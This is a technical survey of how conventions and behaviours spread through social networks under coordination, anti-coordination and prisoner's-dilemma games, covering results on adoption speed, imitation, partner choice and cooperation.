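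The condition α < k − 2 for random networks is the same as q > 1/k. Since 1/k is also the contagion threshold of such a network, spread is slow in exactly the range where one adopter cannot convert a neighbour by best responses. Young's paper shows that if nobody has more than k neighbours and α is above k − 2, spread is fast on every network. Montanari and Saberi also go beyond the logit rule, showing that for a broad class of noisy best responses, including Ellison's constant mistakes, spread is fast on grids and slow on sufficiently well-connected networks.

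### Speed limits that hold on any network

A marketer or a public health agency rarely has a map of who knows whom, and the map would soon be out of date. Kreindler and Young therefore looked for an upper limit on the waiting time that requires no knowledge of the network. They let f(x) be the probability that a player who revises chooses A when a share x of the neighbours use it. With the logit rule and the payoffs of the pure coordination game,

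f(x) = e^(β(1+α)x) / (e^(β(1+α)x) + e^(β(1−x))).

The initial error rate is f(0), the chance of trying A when no neighbour uses it. When A starts well below the level at which it becomes the best response, the curve bends upwards and then flattens.

The convex lower envelope of this curve is the line a string would form if stretched tightly underneath the curve from one end to the other. It follows the curve for a while and then runs straight to the end point at x = 1. When everyone in a network has the same number of neighbours and a share x of the population uses A, the share of neighbours using A, averaged over all players, is also x, however the adopters are arranged. Some players see many adopters and others see none, but the average chance of choosing A cannot be lower than the height of the envelope at x. If the envelope lies above the diagonal for every x up to one half, the number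 of adopters is expected to grow whenever they are a minority.

Let μ be the height of the string at one half, minus one half. When μ is positive, the expected time until half the population uses A is below 0.42/μ on any network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. With an initial error rate of at least 5 per cent, μ is positive whenever α is above 0.83. At exactly 5 per cent and α = 1.1, the expected time is below 60 periods.

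For irregular networks, Kreindler and Young prove a limit of 1/μ periods on the time a better action takes to spread. This limit is under 80 periods when the error rate is at least 5 per cent and α is at least 1.5. In their example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider their choice once a week and initially choose the best response nine times out of ten, the technology becomes widely used in under seven months on any network. The method cannot guarantee a time below 2/ε periods on a general network, where ε is the initial error rate. With a 5 per cent error rate, that is 40 periods, even for an enormous improvement.

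The result for irregular networks weights adopters by their number of links, so it can overstate how far the action has spread. On a star, where the only links are between one hub and everybody else, the weighted share reaches one half as soon as the hub adopts, even if nobody else has.

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, removed this weakness. Their limit counts each person once, and it holds even if influence runs in only one direction or the network keeps changing. They replace the response curve with the straight line L that meets it at x = 1, never rises above it and starts as high as possible at x = 0. If L(0) is positive, the expected time until a share s of the population has adopted is at most

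(7.2/L(0)) × (1 + ln(p/(p − s))),

where p is the point at which the line crosses the diagonal and s is below p.

The upper limit on how long A takes to spread doesn't depend on the network because a straight line describes people who mostly imitate. Each time these people revise their action, they toss a biased coin with some fixed probability and otherwise copy a randomly chosen neighbour. Anyone's current action therefore traces back through a chain of copying to either a coin toss or the original state, in which everybody used B. The expected share of people whose action traces back to a coin toss grows at the same rate on every network. The model's players choose A at least as often as these imitators, so A spreads at least as fast among them on average.

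This generality makes the limit much looser. With α = 1.5 and 5 per cent errors, the formula gives about 420 periods for half the population to adopt, compared with about 70 from Kreindler and Young's weighted version. For large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, a sharper result from Arieli and colleagues gives about 24 periods.

Fast adoption may not last. On a large star network, the hub soon adopts the better action and the others follow, but the hub's next error can lead most of them back to the worse action, B. In a large network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the time before such a reversal grows exponentially with the population.

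Hubs can also help a worse action win. In *The Network Dynamics of Social and Technological Conventions*, Becker (2020) simulated 1,000 players with an average of 20 links, each starting with a different action. In networks where everyone had a similar number of links, the best action became the convention in about 70 per cent of runs. In the most centralised networks, players agreed sooner, but the best action won in only about 15 per cent of runs. In Becker's model an action that nobody uses can never return, so a player's later mistake cannot revive a better action that has died out.

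### Two answers for the same network

For a random network in which everyone has four neighbours and α = 1.5, Montanari and Saberi prove that the waiting time grows exponentially with the population. Kreindler and Young prove that with 5 per cent errors it is below 80 periods for a population of any size. Both results are correct, and they differ mainly because the two papers treat errors differently.

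The adoption threshold in this game is 1/3.5, or about 0.286. A player with one adopter among four neighbours is just below it, at 0.25, so choosing A is only a small mistake. With an initial error rate of 5 per cent, such a player chooses A about 41 per cent of the time. If each of an adopter's four neighbours has more than a one in four chance of following, each adopter leads to more than one new adopter on average. Kreindler and Young's formula for networks in which every player has four neighbours then gives a limit of about 17 periods.

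The 41 per cent figure falls as players make fewer errors. At an initial error rate of 0.1 per cent, the figure is 30 per cent and the limit rises to 840 periods. At an error rate of about 0.015 per cent, or one error in 6,600, the figure reaches 25 per cent and the guarantee no longer holds. Montanari and Saberi study what happens as the error rate approaches zero. A player with only one neighbour who has adopted the better action then almost never follows, and the barrier in the table above determines the waiting time.

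The two results also use different targets. Kreindler and Young measure the time until half the population adopts the better action, while Montanari and Saberi measure the time until everyone does. Only the first target makes sense in a large population with a fixed error rate, because somebody is nearly always making a mistake.

A third difference is that the chance of an error depends on a player's total payoff in Montanari and Saberi's model, but only on the share of neighbours using A in Kreindler and Young's. On this network, where everyone has four neighbours, the two rules are the same apart from the scale of β, but on other networks they can differ greatly. If β is set so that a person with four neighbours, all on B, tries A 5 per cent of the time, a person with 40 neighbours, all on B, would still do so 5 per cent of the time under the share rule, but only about once in six trillion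 revisions under the total-payoff rule. No limit on how long A takes to spread could hold for all networks under the total-payoff rule, because people with enough contacts would hardly ever try anything new.

Kreindler and Young justify the share rule by assuming that the random shock to each player's payoffs is the same for all contacts in a given period. This seems reasonable if, for example, the old software crashes all day. If the shocks came separately from each contact, they would partly cancel out, and it would be harder to get well-connected people to switch.

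The network matters most when people rarely make mistakes and the new action is only moderately better. When the new action is much better and people make mistakes fairly often, the network affects how many weeks adoption takes, but not whether it happens within a lifetime.

### Do long links help or hinder?

A disease needs only one contact to spread, so an epidemic moves faster when links join distant people or when some people have very many contacts. In their 2009 summary, Montanari and Saberi point out that in coordination games the better action spreads slowly on well-connected networks, including those in which a few people have very many links. They argue that this casts doubt on describing new technologies and political beliefs as "viral".

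The sociologists Centola and Macy had already reached a similar view in a different way in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). They distinguished simple contagion, where one contact is enough, from complex contagion, where people need to see several adopters. Like the bridges between groups described earlier, a long link cannot pass on a complex contagion by itself. In their simulations, replacing some local links with random ones made complex contagion faster, but replacing too many could prevent it from spreading at all.

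Different links determine whether a behaviour can start spreading and how fast it then moves. In *Speed vs Resilience in Contagion*, Koh and Morris (2022) place people along an infinite line, where each person gives less weight to others the further away they are. A starts to spread from a stretch of adopters if the person at its edge gives them a combined weight above q, which depends on nearby links. Once the stretch is very long, the furthest person willing to adopt is the one whose combined weight on the adopters equals q, so the speed depends on distant links.

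Suppose q = 1/3 and the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre. A then needs a starting stretch of about 0.97 kilometres and eventually advances by about 0.43 kilometres per period on each side. If the standard deviation is 10 kilometres, A moves ten times as fast but needs a starting stretch ten times as long. Koh and Morris prove that, at every q below one half, shifting weight from near to far always makes A spread faster but need a longer starting stretch.

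They also find that the trade-off can be avoided for behaviours with a low threshold. If people replace links of middling length with some very short and some very long ones, A can both start more easily and spread faster. Links of middling length hinder a new behaviour because they are too long to help it start and too short to carry it far.

Koh and Morris's players never make errors. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) show that with a small amount of noise, long links can speed up the spread of A. They start with a ring of n people who each have two neighbours on either side and adopt A once two neighbours have. Starting from two adjacent adopters, A reaches two more people per round and covers the ring in about n/2 rounds. Noise can at most double this speed. They then keep each person's links to the nearest neighbour on either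 side and replace the others with random links, keeping the average number of neighbours at about four. Without noise, A no longer reaches everyone.

Now suppose each person with only one adopting neighbour adopts with a small probability in each round. These early adoptions let A spread slowly along the ring. Once an unbroken stretch of adopters is somewhat longer than √n, it has so many random links that two of them probably lead to the same distant person. That person then has two adopting neighbours and adopts, starting a new stretch. Eckles and colleagues prove that, in large populations, A spreads faster on the rewired network than on the original ring if the chance of early adoption is well above 1/√n. For a million people, 1/√n is 0.1 per cent. If people need to see three adopters, the corresponding figure is 1 per cent.

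This much noise seems realistic. Eckles and colleagues cite field studies in which many people adopted after seeing a single adopter, and in which seeing one more raised the adoption rate less than fivefold. In their simulations on hundreds of real social networks, adoption also spread faster when new links were random than when they joined friends of friends.

The result does not carry over directly to coordination games, for two reasons. First, people in the model need a fixed number of adopting neighbours, whereas in a coordination game they need a fixed share, so additional links of any kind raise the number of adopters a person needs. Second, and more importantly, the main result treats adoption as permanent. It still holds if adopters occasionally switch back, but if everyone reconsiders in every round regardless of their previous choice, noise no longer makes long links help the action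 spread, because early adopters return to B before anyone joins them.

Players in a local interaction game can return to their old action after trying the better one, which helps to explain why Montanari and Saberi find that the better action spreads so slowly on random networks. Their result is therefore a better guide to habits that people can easily drop, such as a form of greeting. Eckles and colleagues' model fits purchases and other decisions that people seldom reverse. A campaign to spread these would probably work faster by connecting distant groups than by adding links within them.

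## Simultaneous revision, imitation and choice of partners

Most of the results so far assume that players revise one at a time, respond to what their neighbours are doing now, and keep the same neighbours. Without these assumptions, a population may never settle down, or it may settle on a different convention if the risk-dominant action yields a lower payoff than the alternative.

Auletta and colleagues divide a learning process into a selection rule, which determines who revises in each period, and an update rule, which determines what those players choose. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026) make the same division in *Awareness in collective decision-making*. Any selection rule can be combined with any update rule. If players give best responses one at a time, a coordination game always ends in an equilibrium, a standard result that *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) also cites.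 The game may not end in an equilibrium if all players give best responses at once.

### When everyone revises at once

If two mismatched players have no other neighbours and both revise in every period, they swap actions for ever, however much better A is. The same thing happens on a ring of 100 people if A and B players initially alternate around it.

If all players on a finite network with two-way links revise at once by a threshold rule, the population always ends either in a fixed state or in a cycle between two states. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson (2026) cite this theorem, due to Goles and Olivos, in *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete*.

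In *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information*, Tamuz and Tessler (2013) give a short proof that everyone eventually does what they did two periods earlier, for the case where the two actions are equally good and everyone has an odd number of neighbours, so that ties never arise. They count the mismatches between each player's action in period t + 1 and each neighbour's action in period t. Because links run both ways, the previous period's count also equals the number of mismatches between players' actions in period t − 1 and their neighbours' actions in period t. The choices of period t + 1 are best responses to the actions of period t, so the new count cannot be higher than the previous one, and it is lower if anyone's choice differs from their choice in period t − 1. The count cannot fall for ever, so eventually everyone's choice is the same as it was two periods earlier. The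 argument also works when A is better, provided each match is weighted by its edge potential.

According to Gärtner and Zehmakan (2017), in *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata*, the number of periods needed to reach the final pattern on a square grid whose opposite edges join up is at most proportional to the number of players. They also cite networks on which it grows almost as fast as the square of the number of players.

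How players handle ties between actions strongly affects which actions survive. Gärtner and Zehmakan start each player on an n-by-n grid on A independently with probability p. If the two actions are equally good and players keep their current action in a tie, both actions survive when each starts with a share well above 1/√n. As on the infinite grid, a two-by-two block of A-players is enough to preserve A. There are about n² places for such a block, and each starts entirely on A with probability p⁴, so at least one such block is likely to exist when n²p⁴ is large.

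If A is even slightly better, ties go to A instead. A then takes over the whole grid if its starting share is well above 1/√(log n). This quantity tends to zero very slowly. With a million players along each side it is about 0.27, compared with 0.001 for 1/√n, so the theorem is of little use for grids of realistic size.

It is also hard to predict what a particular player will do before the population settles. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson prove that this problem is P-complete on the grid, even with two equally good actions. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and using many processors at once would probably not be dramatically faster than simulating the periods in order. Cristopher Moore had conjectured the opposite in 1997. They prove the result by building logic circuits out of players, in which the timing of a wave of switching, either on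 time or two periods late, represents "true" or "false".

### How inertia restores convergence

The two-player cycle depends on both players revising at the same time. If each of the two mismatched players independently revises with probability p in each period, they match as soon as exactly one of them revises, which has probability 2p(1 − p) per period. Matching takes two periods on average when p is 1/2 and about 50 when p is 0.99. Weidenholzer notes that a single mistake can also break cycles of this kind.

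In a large population, a moderate amount of inertia may not be enough. Penna and Viennot consider a network with two equally large sides, in which each player is linked to everyone on the other side. Let the two actions be equally good and p = 1/2. Suppose two thirds of the left side use A and two thirds of the right side use B. Everyone on the left then prefers B. Half of the A-players there revise, which leaves one third of the left side on A and two thirds on B. The right side changes in the opposite way, so the two sides swap roles, and they swap back in the next period. Chance eventually breaks the pattern, but the expected time this takes grows exponentially with the population.

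Penna and Viennot also prove that convergence is fast if players revise rarely enough. Suppose nobody has more than D neighbours and everyone revises in each period with a probability somewhat below 1/D. Two linked players then seldom move together, so the potential Φ rises on average in every period until the population reaches an equilibrium. The expected time to reach it is at most proportional to the initial number of mismatched links divided by the probability of revising. Players do not need to know D, because it is also enough for each player with d neighbours to revise with a probability somewhat below 1/(2d).

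This condition seems realistic for many conventions. Someone who reconsiders their messaging app about once a month has roughly a 1 in 30 chance of doing so on a given day. If people can see each other's choices within a day, the guarantee covers networks in which everyone has fewer than about 30 contacts.

### Logit revision by everyone at once

Auletta and colleagues study the logit rule when all players revise at once. Errors break the cycles that simultaneous revision can otherwise produce, and play has a single long-run distribution, but it can differ greatly from the one reached when players revise one at a time.

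For two players in the pure coordination game with payoffs of 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, the long-run probabilities at β = 1 are:

| | One at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 61.0% | 48.0% |
| Both on B | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Mismatched | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Average number on A | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The pair spends far more time mismatched when both players revise at once than when they revise one at a time, but the average number of A-players is exactly the same. Each player's next action depends only on the other's present action, so the first player's actions in odd periods and the second player's in even periods form one chain of responses. The remaining actions form a second chain that never affects the first. Within each chain the players take turns, which leads to the same long-run distribution as revising one at a time in random order. In any period, the pair's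 state combines one action from each chain, so the two actions are independent.

The same argument applies to any bipartite network, such as a tree or an ordinary square grid, with its two sides in place of the two players. Both selection rules therefore give the same average adoption and the same average difference between the number of links joining two A-players and the number joining two B-players.

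On other networks, Auletta and colleagues prove that average adoption under the two rules differs by at most a factor of e^(4βw). Here w is the smallest total weight of links whose removal would make the network bipartite, and a link's weight is the largest possible difference in its edge potential. The bound can be very loose. For a triangle with the same payoffs and β = 1, w is 2 and the factor is e⁸, or about 3,000, but direct calculation gives an average of 2.78 A-players when the three revise one at a time and 2.88 when they revise simultaneously.

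A Markov chain is reversible if, in the long run, it moves from any state x to any state y as often as from y to x. When players revise one at a time by the logit rule, the chain is reversible for every game with a potential. Auletta and colleagues prove that when all players revise at once by the same rule, the chain is reversible only for local interaction games, where the potential is a sum over pairs of players.

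The process is reversible for a coordination game on a network. Let S(x, y) be the sum of the edge potentials when each player's action in y is paired with each neighbour's action in x. The probability of moving from x to y is then e^(βS(x, y))/Z(x), where Z(x) depends only on x. Since the sum counts every link in both directions, S(x, y) equals S(y, x). If the long-run probability of each state x is proportional to Z(x), moves from x to y are therefore as frequent as moves from y to x, with both frequencies proportional to e^(βS(x, y)). The proof that best-response cycles have length at most two uses the same symmetry.

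The mixing time is the number of periods after which the distribution of states is close to the long-run one from every starting state. "Close" usually means that no event's probability differs by more than 1/4 between the two distributions. With two players, two equally good actions and a gain Δ from matching, each player fails to match the other's last action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)). The pair switches between matched and mismatched only when exactly one player errs, which takes about 11 periods on average when βΔ = 3 and about 200 when βΔ = 6. The mixing time grows in proportion to e^(βΔ), as it does when players revise one at a time. Auletta and colleagues also prove that it grows exponentially in β when everyone is linked to everyone. For coordination games on other networks, they prove only that it grows at most exponentially.

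The mixing time stays bounded as β grows, however, if every player has a dominant action, one that does at least as well as any other whatever the neighbours do. With m actions, the logit rule gives the dominant one a probability of at least 1/m at every β. All n players therefore choose their dominant actions together with probability at least 1/mⁿ in each period, whatever the state, so the mixing time is at most of order mⁿ periods. For 100 players with two actions, this bound is about 2¹⁰⁰ periods, which is far too long to be useful.

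In *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues study distributions that a population reaches quickly and then stays close to for a long time. They show that when players on a ring revise one at a time, there is such a distribution for every starting state. An observer who knows the starting state can therefore make useful forecasts of these players' behaviour even when the mixing time is long.

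### Learning from past play

All the update rules so far use only the latest period. In fictitious play, each player assumes that a neighbour will play A with probability equal to the share of past periods in which that neighbour played A, and chooses a best response to these beliefs. With two actions, the player averages these shares over the neighbours and compares the average with q.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in the 1990s that in any finite game with a potential, including local interaction games on every finite network, the shares approach the set of equilibria even though all players revise at once. But the shares may approach a mixed equilibrium while the players' actual choices never form an equilibrium.

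Two players try to match each other's action, and matching on A is as good as matching on B. One starts on A and the other on B. In each later period, both choose the action the other has used more often so far, and a player who sees a tie keeps their present action. The first player's choices are then A, B, B, A, A, B, B and so on, and the second player always does the opposite. Each uses A half the time, so each expects to match in half of all periods, but they never match.

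The players cannot mismatch for ever if A is better. While they mismatch, their shares of A add up to one, so the shares cannot both stay close to a threshold below one half. With α = 1, the players start on A and B and then swap. Each has now seen the other use A half the time, which is above the threshold of one third, so both use A from then on. Under simultaneous best responses, the same two players would swap for ever.

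No-regret rules guarantee that, in the long run, a player earns on average at least as much as any single action would have earned against what the neighbours actually did. In the pure coordination game, the earlier argument about the worst equilibrium then also applies to average payoffs. Each player who follows such a rule earns at least 1/(2 + α) of what they would earn if everyone used A, even if play never settles.

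In reinforcement learning, players do not need to know the payoffs or see what their neighbours do. They become more likely to repeat an action the more payoff they have received from it. In a simple version, each player gives every action a weight, chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the weights, and adds each payoff to the weight of the action that produced it.

Suppose two players start with weights of 1 on both actions and α = 1. A mismatch gives a payoff of zero and leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not cause a cycle. If their first match is on A, the weight of A rises to 3 and each player uses A next time with probability 3/4. If it is on B, the weight of B rises to 2 and each uses B next time with probability 2/3. The better action has an advantage, but chance in the early rounds can establish either one. On a larger network, separate groups may also learn different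 actions, since each player learns only from payoffs with their own neighbours.

Ye and colleagues describe a rule that uses very little history. With probability u, a player adopts whichever action has gained users since the previous period, and otherwise gives a best response to a few randomly chosen contacts. Suppose a handful of people start using A in a large population where everybody else uses B. In the next period, about a share u of the population follows the trend. If u is well above q and players have enough contacts to see this, most of the others soon follow, however few people started. A small drop in A's share likewise sends trend followers back to B.

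### Copying successful neighbours

People who do not know the payoffs may copy whoever is doing best. In the earlier game, players who match get 3 each on A and 4 each on B, and in a mismatch the A-player gets 2 and the B-player gets nothing. Best responses with random errors select A in this game, but imitation can select B.

Weidenholzer explains the idea with a version of a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo. In each period, players meet in random pairs, and those who revise copy the action of whoever earned the most. Suppose all 100 players use A and two choose B by mistake. If these two happen to meet, they earn 4 each, more than anyone else, and everyone who revises copies them. Two errors are therefore enough to leave A. Leaving B takes at least 50 errors, because any two B-players who meet will earn the highest payoff and be copied. B is therefore the stochastically stable convention.

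A player who gives a best response considers how B would do against the people they actually face, whereas an imitator sees only how well B did for somebody else and so gives no weight to the risk of being mismatched. But the outcome under imitation depends on who meets whom. If everyone meets everyone in each period and players copy the action with the higher average payoff, A again prevails.

On a ring, the result depends on the number of neighbours. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer let players copy the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, two adjacent B-players among A-players earn 4 each, while the A-players beside them earn 5, so B disappears. Two adjacent A-players among B-players survive, because they earn 5 each and the B-players beside them earn only 4, so A is the stable convention.

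With three neighbours on each side, six adjacent B-players can convert the whole ring. The two in the middle each earn 20, since five of their neighbours play B. The A-player at each border sees one of them, and no A-player can earn more than 18, so the border player switches to B. B is then the stable convention if the ring has more than 36 players.

Seeing slightly further has the same effect as having more neighbours. Suppose players interact with one neighbour on each side but can also see how their neighbours' neighbours are doing. The middle player in a row of three B-players earns 8, the highest possible payoff. The nearest A-player on either side sees this and switches to B. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer extend this result to general networks, provided the number of separate neighbourhoods exceeds the number of players in the smallest one.

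These results assume that people know how much others earn, which is easier to judge for farmers comparing harvests than for people comparing messaging apps. Comparing total earnings can also mislead on an irregular network, where someone may earn more simply because they have more contacts. A later section considers whether imitation can also sustain cooperation.

### Moving away and choosing links

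A risk-dominant action spreads through a fixed network because players cannot avoid neighbours who use it. In Ely's model, as Weidenholzer describes it, players live on two islands and can leave such neighbours by moving. They care about their average payoff from the people on their own island. When they revise, they choose both an action and an island.

Suppose 100 people live on one island and use A, earning 3 on average. One person moves to the empty island by mistake and uses B. Anyone who joins this person and also uses B can expect to earn 4, so everyone else soon follows. One error is therefore enough to move the population from A to B, while the reverse takes about 40, so B, the payoff-dominant convention, prevails.

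Anwar shows that limited space can preserve both conventions. Suppose 100 people live on two islands that hold at most 70 each. If both islands use A, one may at times have only 30 people, and errors by about 18 of them can establish B there. That island then fills up to 70, and returning it to A takes about 28 errors. In the long run, B prevails on the full island and A on the other. If each island holds only 55, it takes about 27 errors to establish B and about 22 to return to A, and A prevails on both. In this game, the long-run outcome changes at a capacity of 60.

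Moving to an island means giving up all one's relationships at once, which Weidenholzer considers hard to justify. Goyal and Vega-Redondo instead let players choose individual links. In the version Weidenholzer presents, each player pays a cost κ for every link they form and earns payoffs only from those links. Players choose their links and actions at the same time and care about their total payoff.

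If κ is above zero, a B-player has no reason to form a link to an A-player, since it would pay nothing. An A-player still forms links to B-players as long as κ is below 2. Let x be the share of the population on A. The average payoff per possible contact is 3x + 2(1 − x) − κ for an A-player and (1 − x)(4 − κ) for a B-player. They are equal when x = 2/(5 − κ). If κ is between 2 and 3, each type forms links only to its own kind, and the corresponding share is (4 − κ)/(7 − 2κ). This gives:

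| Cost of a link, κ | Share on A at which both actions pay the same | Convention selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | A |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | B |
| 2 | 0.67 | B |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | B |

The selected convention changes at κ = 1, where the share is one half. In general, the critical cost is a + c − b. Higher costs favour B because B-players do not pay for links to A-players, while A-players either pay for links that bring them little or give them up.

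Jackson and Watts reach a somewhat different result in a model where a link needs the consent of both players, both pay for it, and players choose links and actions separately. Low linking costs again select the risk-dominant convention, but with high costs both conventions are stochastically stable. Two players who switch by mistake can link to each other, and others can then join them one error at a time, so the population can move gradually between conventions in either direction.

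Free movement favours B in Ely's model, while nearly free links favour A in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's. Weidenholzer attributes this difference mainly to the payoffs. Players who care about their average payoff prefer a few contacts who play B to many who play A. Players who care about their total payoff link to everyone when links are nearly free, so the choice of partners makes no difference. Ely also found that the risk-dominant action can win on the islands if players care about their total payoff.

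Staudigl and Weidenholzer limit the number of links each player can have, so a link to an A-player now takes the place of a possible link to a B-player. Players settle on the payoff-dominant convention if the limit is low or links are costly, and on the risk-dominant one only if they can have many links at little cost. Choosing partners is therefore more likely to lead to the better convention among business partners, who can manage only a few close relationships, than among users of a messaging service, who can easily add another contact.

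## Games in which neighbours want to differ or can exploit each other

In anti-coordination games, each player does best by differing from the other, so d > a and c > b. For example, nearby radio stations want different frequencies, and a bidder at an auction may do better by choosing items that others overlook. In the prisoner's dilemma, one action gives a higher payoff whatever the neighbours do, but everyone is worse off if they all choose it than if they all choose the other. Both games still have a potential function, but neither convention is an equilibrium in an anti-coordination game, and only one is in the prisoner's dilemma.

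### Anti-coordination and cuts

In an anti-coordination game, a player prefers A when the share of neighbours using A is below q. The formulas for q and the potential Φ stay the same, but a − d and b − c are now negative, so every link between two like players lowers Φ. Suppose a mismatch pays both players 1 and a match pays nothing. Φ equals the number of links between unlike players minus the total number of links. Finding an equilibrium is therefore the local max-cut problem described earlier, with equal weights on all links. A cut divides the players into two groups, its size is the number of links between them, and an equilibrium is a local maximum of that size.

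In equilibrium, at least half of each player's neighbours choose the other action. At least half of all links therefore join players who choose different actions, so the total payoff is at least half the maximum. As in coordination games, if players switch one at a time to a better action, they soon reach an equilibrium. But finding the largest cut, the division of players between the two actions that puts the most links between them, is NP-hard.

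On a triangle, at least one link must join two players who use the same action. If one player uses A and two use B, the cut has size 2, which is the maximum. The A-player differs from both neighbours, and each B-player differs from one neighbour and is indifferent between A and B. All six states with a two-to-one split are equilibria.

On a square, players who alternate between A and B differ on all four links. A state with two adjacent A-players and two adjacent B-players is also an equilibrium, although its players differ on only two links (a cut of size 2). Each player has one neighbour who makes the same choice and one who makes the other, so nobody gains by switching alone.

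Random errors under the logit rule favour the better pattern. The long-run distribution is still proportional to e^(βΦ), because the proof requires only that the game have a potential. On the square, the population spends 55 per cent of its time in the two alternating states at β = 1 and 90 per cent at β = 2. As errors become rarer, the logit rule selects the largest cut, just as it selects the risk-dominant convention in a coordination game.

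The square is bipartite, meaning that its nodes can be split into two groups with links only between the groups. When q is one half, swapping the names of the two actions in one group turns anti-coordination into coordination, and the alternating states become the two conventions. The same is true of every bipartite network, so the earlier results for two equally good actions carry over. A triangle cannot be split this way. At other values of q, renaming gives the two groups different thresholds, q and 1 − q, and coordination and anti-coordination games can then behave very differently even on a bipartite network.

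### The two games on the same networks

Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, compare coordination and anti-coordination under best responses, with one player revising at a time. At q = 0.37, the number of equilibria is:

| Network | Coordination | Anti-coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 2 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 2 |
| Line of 50 players | 2 | 1,221,537 |
| Row of 8 hubs with 42 other players attached | 256 | 256 |

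The figures for the line come from Xia and colleagues, and the others follow from the same rule. On the line, a coordinating player switches to A if either neighbour uses it, so only the two conventions are stable. An anti-coordinating player uses A only if neither neighbour does. Any pattern with one or two B-players between successive A-players, and at most one B-player at each end, is therefore an equilibrium. Each extra player raises the number of these equilibria by about a third.

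In the row of hubs, each hub has five or six contacts who know nobody else. Depending on the game, these contacts all copy their hub or all do the opposite, and they outweigh the neighbouring hubs. Each hub can therefore settle on either action, so both games have 2⁸ equilibria.

Xia and colleagues studied random networks of 30 players with four neighbours each on average. They found that more clustering reduced the number of equilibria in coordination games and increased it in anti-coordination games. A tightly knit group tends to settle on one action when its members want to match, but can divide in many ways when they want to differ. Having a few dominant hubs reduced the number of equilibria in both games.

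Players generally switched actions more times before reaching equilibrium in coordination games than in games where neighbours want to differ. When neighbours want to differ, five players in a row who all use A can reach an alternating pattern after two of them switch. In a coordination game, a row that starts as ABABA may first become ABBBA and then AAAAA, so the middle player switches twice. The number of switches does not directly give the number of periods, because it leaves out the time players spend reconsidering without switching.

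Xia and colleagues tested robustness by adding one random link to a population in equilibrium and counting how many players ended up with a different action. Coordination was usually more robust because the population had usually reached a convention, which no new link can upset. In an anti-coordination game, the new link may join two players who use the same action. Coordination's advantage therefore depends partly on which equilibrium play tends to reach, and some equilibria in which both actions coexist are fragile.

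### Public goods that neighbours share

Actions can also vary in degree. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study players who choose a level of effort between 0 and 1. One example is heating a flat, which also warms the flats next door. If player i's effort is xᵢ, a typical payoff is

xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − δxᵢ × (total effort of i's neighbours),

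where δ measures how far neighbours' effort replaces one's own. The best response is 1 minus δ times the neighbours' total effort, or zero if that is negative. These payoffs are not purely a sum of two-player games, because the first two terms depend only on the player's own effort. An equivalent game nevertheless has a potential, so an equilibrium exists and best responses can reach it.

With two linked players and δ below 1, both efforts approach 1/(1 + δ). If the players take turns to respond, each response multiplies the remaining distance by δ. One response halves the distance at δ = 0.5, but halving it takes about 69 responses at δ = 0.99. Misiak and Dziubiński prove that on any network the distance shrinks exponentially near a stable equilibrium, but that the rate falls towards zero as δ approaches the value at which the equilibrium becomes unstable.

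Play can also seem to reach an equilibrium and then change again. Suppose five players stand in a line, δ = 0.99, and the middle player stops contributing early on. The two players on each side slowly approach efforts of about 0.503 each. The middle player's two neighbours then together replace 0.995 units of effort, slightly less than the 1 needed to keep the middle player inactive, so after a long delay the middle player starts contributing again. Eventually the first, third and fifth players contribute fully and the others contribute nothing. In 10,000 simulated runs, about a fifth converged slowly in this way.

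### Why copying can sustain cooperation

In the simplest prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses c for each neighbour and gives that neighbour b, with b greater than c. A defector loses nothing and gives nothing. (From here on, these definitions of b and c replace those in the earlier payoff matrix.) A player with k neighbours gains ck by defecting, whatever the neighbours do. Best responses therefore lead to universal defection on every network, although each player would earn k(b − c) if everyone cooperated. Under the logit rule, each player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(βck)), independently of everyone else, so it makes no difference who is linked to whom.

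The network matters if players copy successful neighbours. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May studied players on a grid who interact only with their four or eight nearest neighbours. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* describes this set-up as pioneering. In each period, every player copies the neighbour with the highest payoff, or keeps their own action if no neighbour did better.

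Suppose each player has four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 7 each from each other, a defector earns 10 from a cooperator, and nobody earns anything from a defector. Along a straight border, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 21, while the defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns 10. The defector therefore copies the cooperator, and the cluster of cooperators expands. But a lone defector among cooperators earns 40, and all four neighbours copy it. EvoLudo, a website with simulations of such games, shows that clusters of cooperators can expand along straight edges but are vulnerable at corners and along ragged edges. Symmetrical starting arrangements can produce patterns that look like a kaleidoscope.

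Spatial structure helps cooperation in only some games. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of space in 2×2 games*, found that it helps in the prisoner's dilemma over a small but important range of payoffs. According to EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, placing players on a grid reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, an anti-coordination game in which a player would rather do all the work than leave it undone.

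### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, derived a condition for cooperation to spread when players copy at random but favour those with higher payoffs:

b/c > k.

In the main model, a randomly chosen player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy, with chances proportional to their fitness. In social terms, a person drops their old action and copies a neighbour, with more successful neighbours more likely to be copied. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator's chance of taking over a population of N players is greater than 1/N, which is what it would be if payoffs had no effect.

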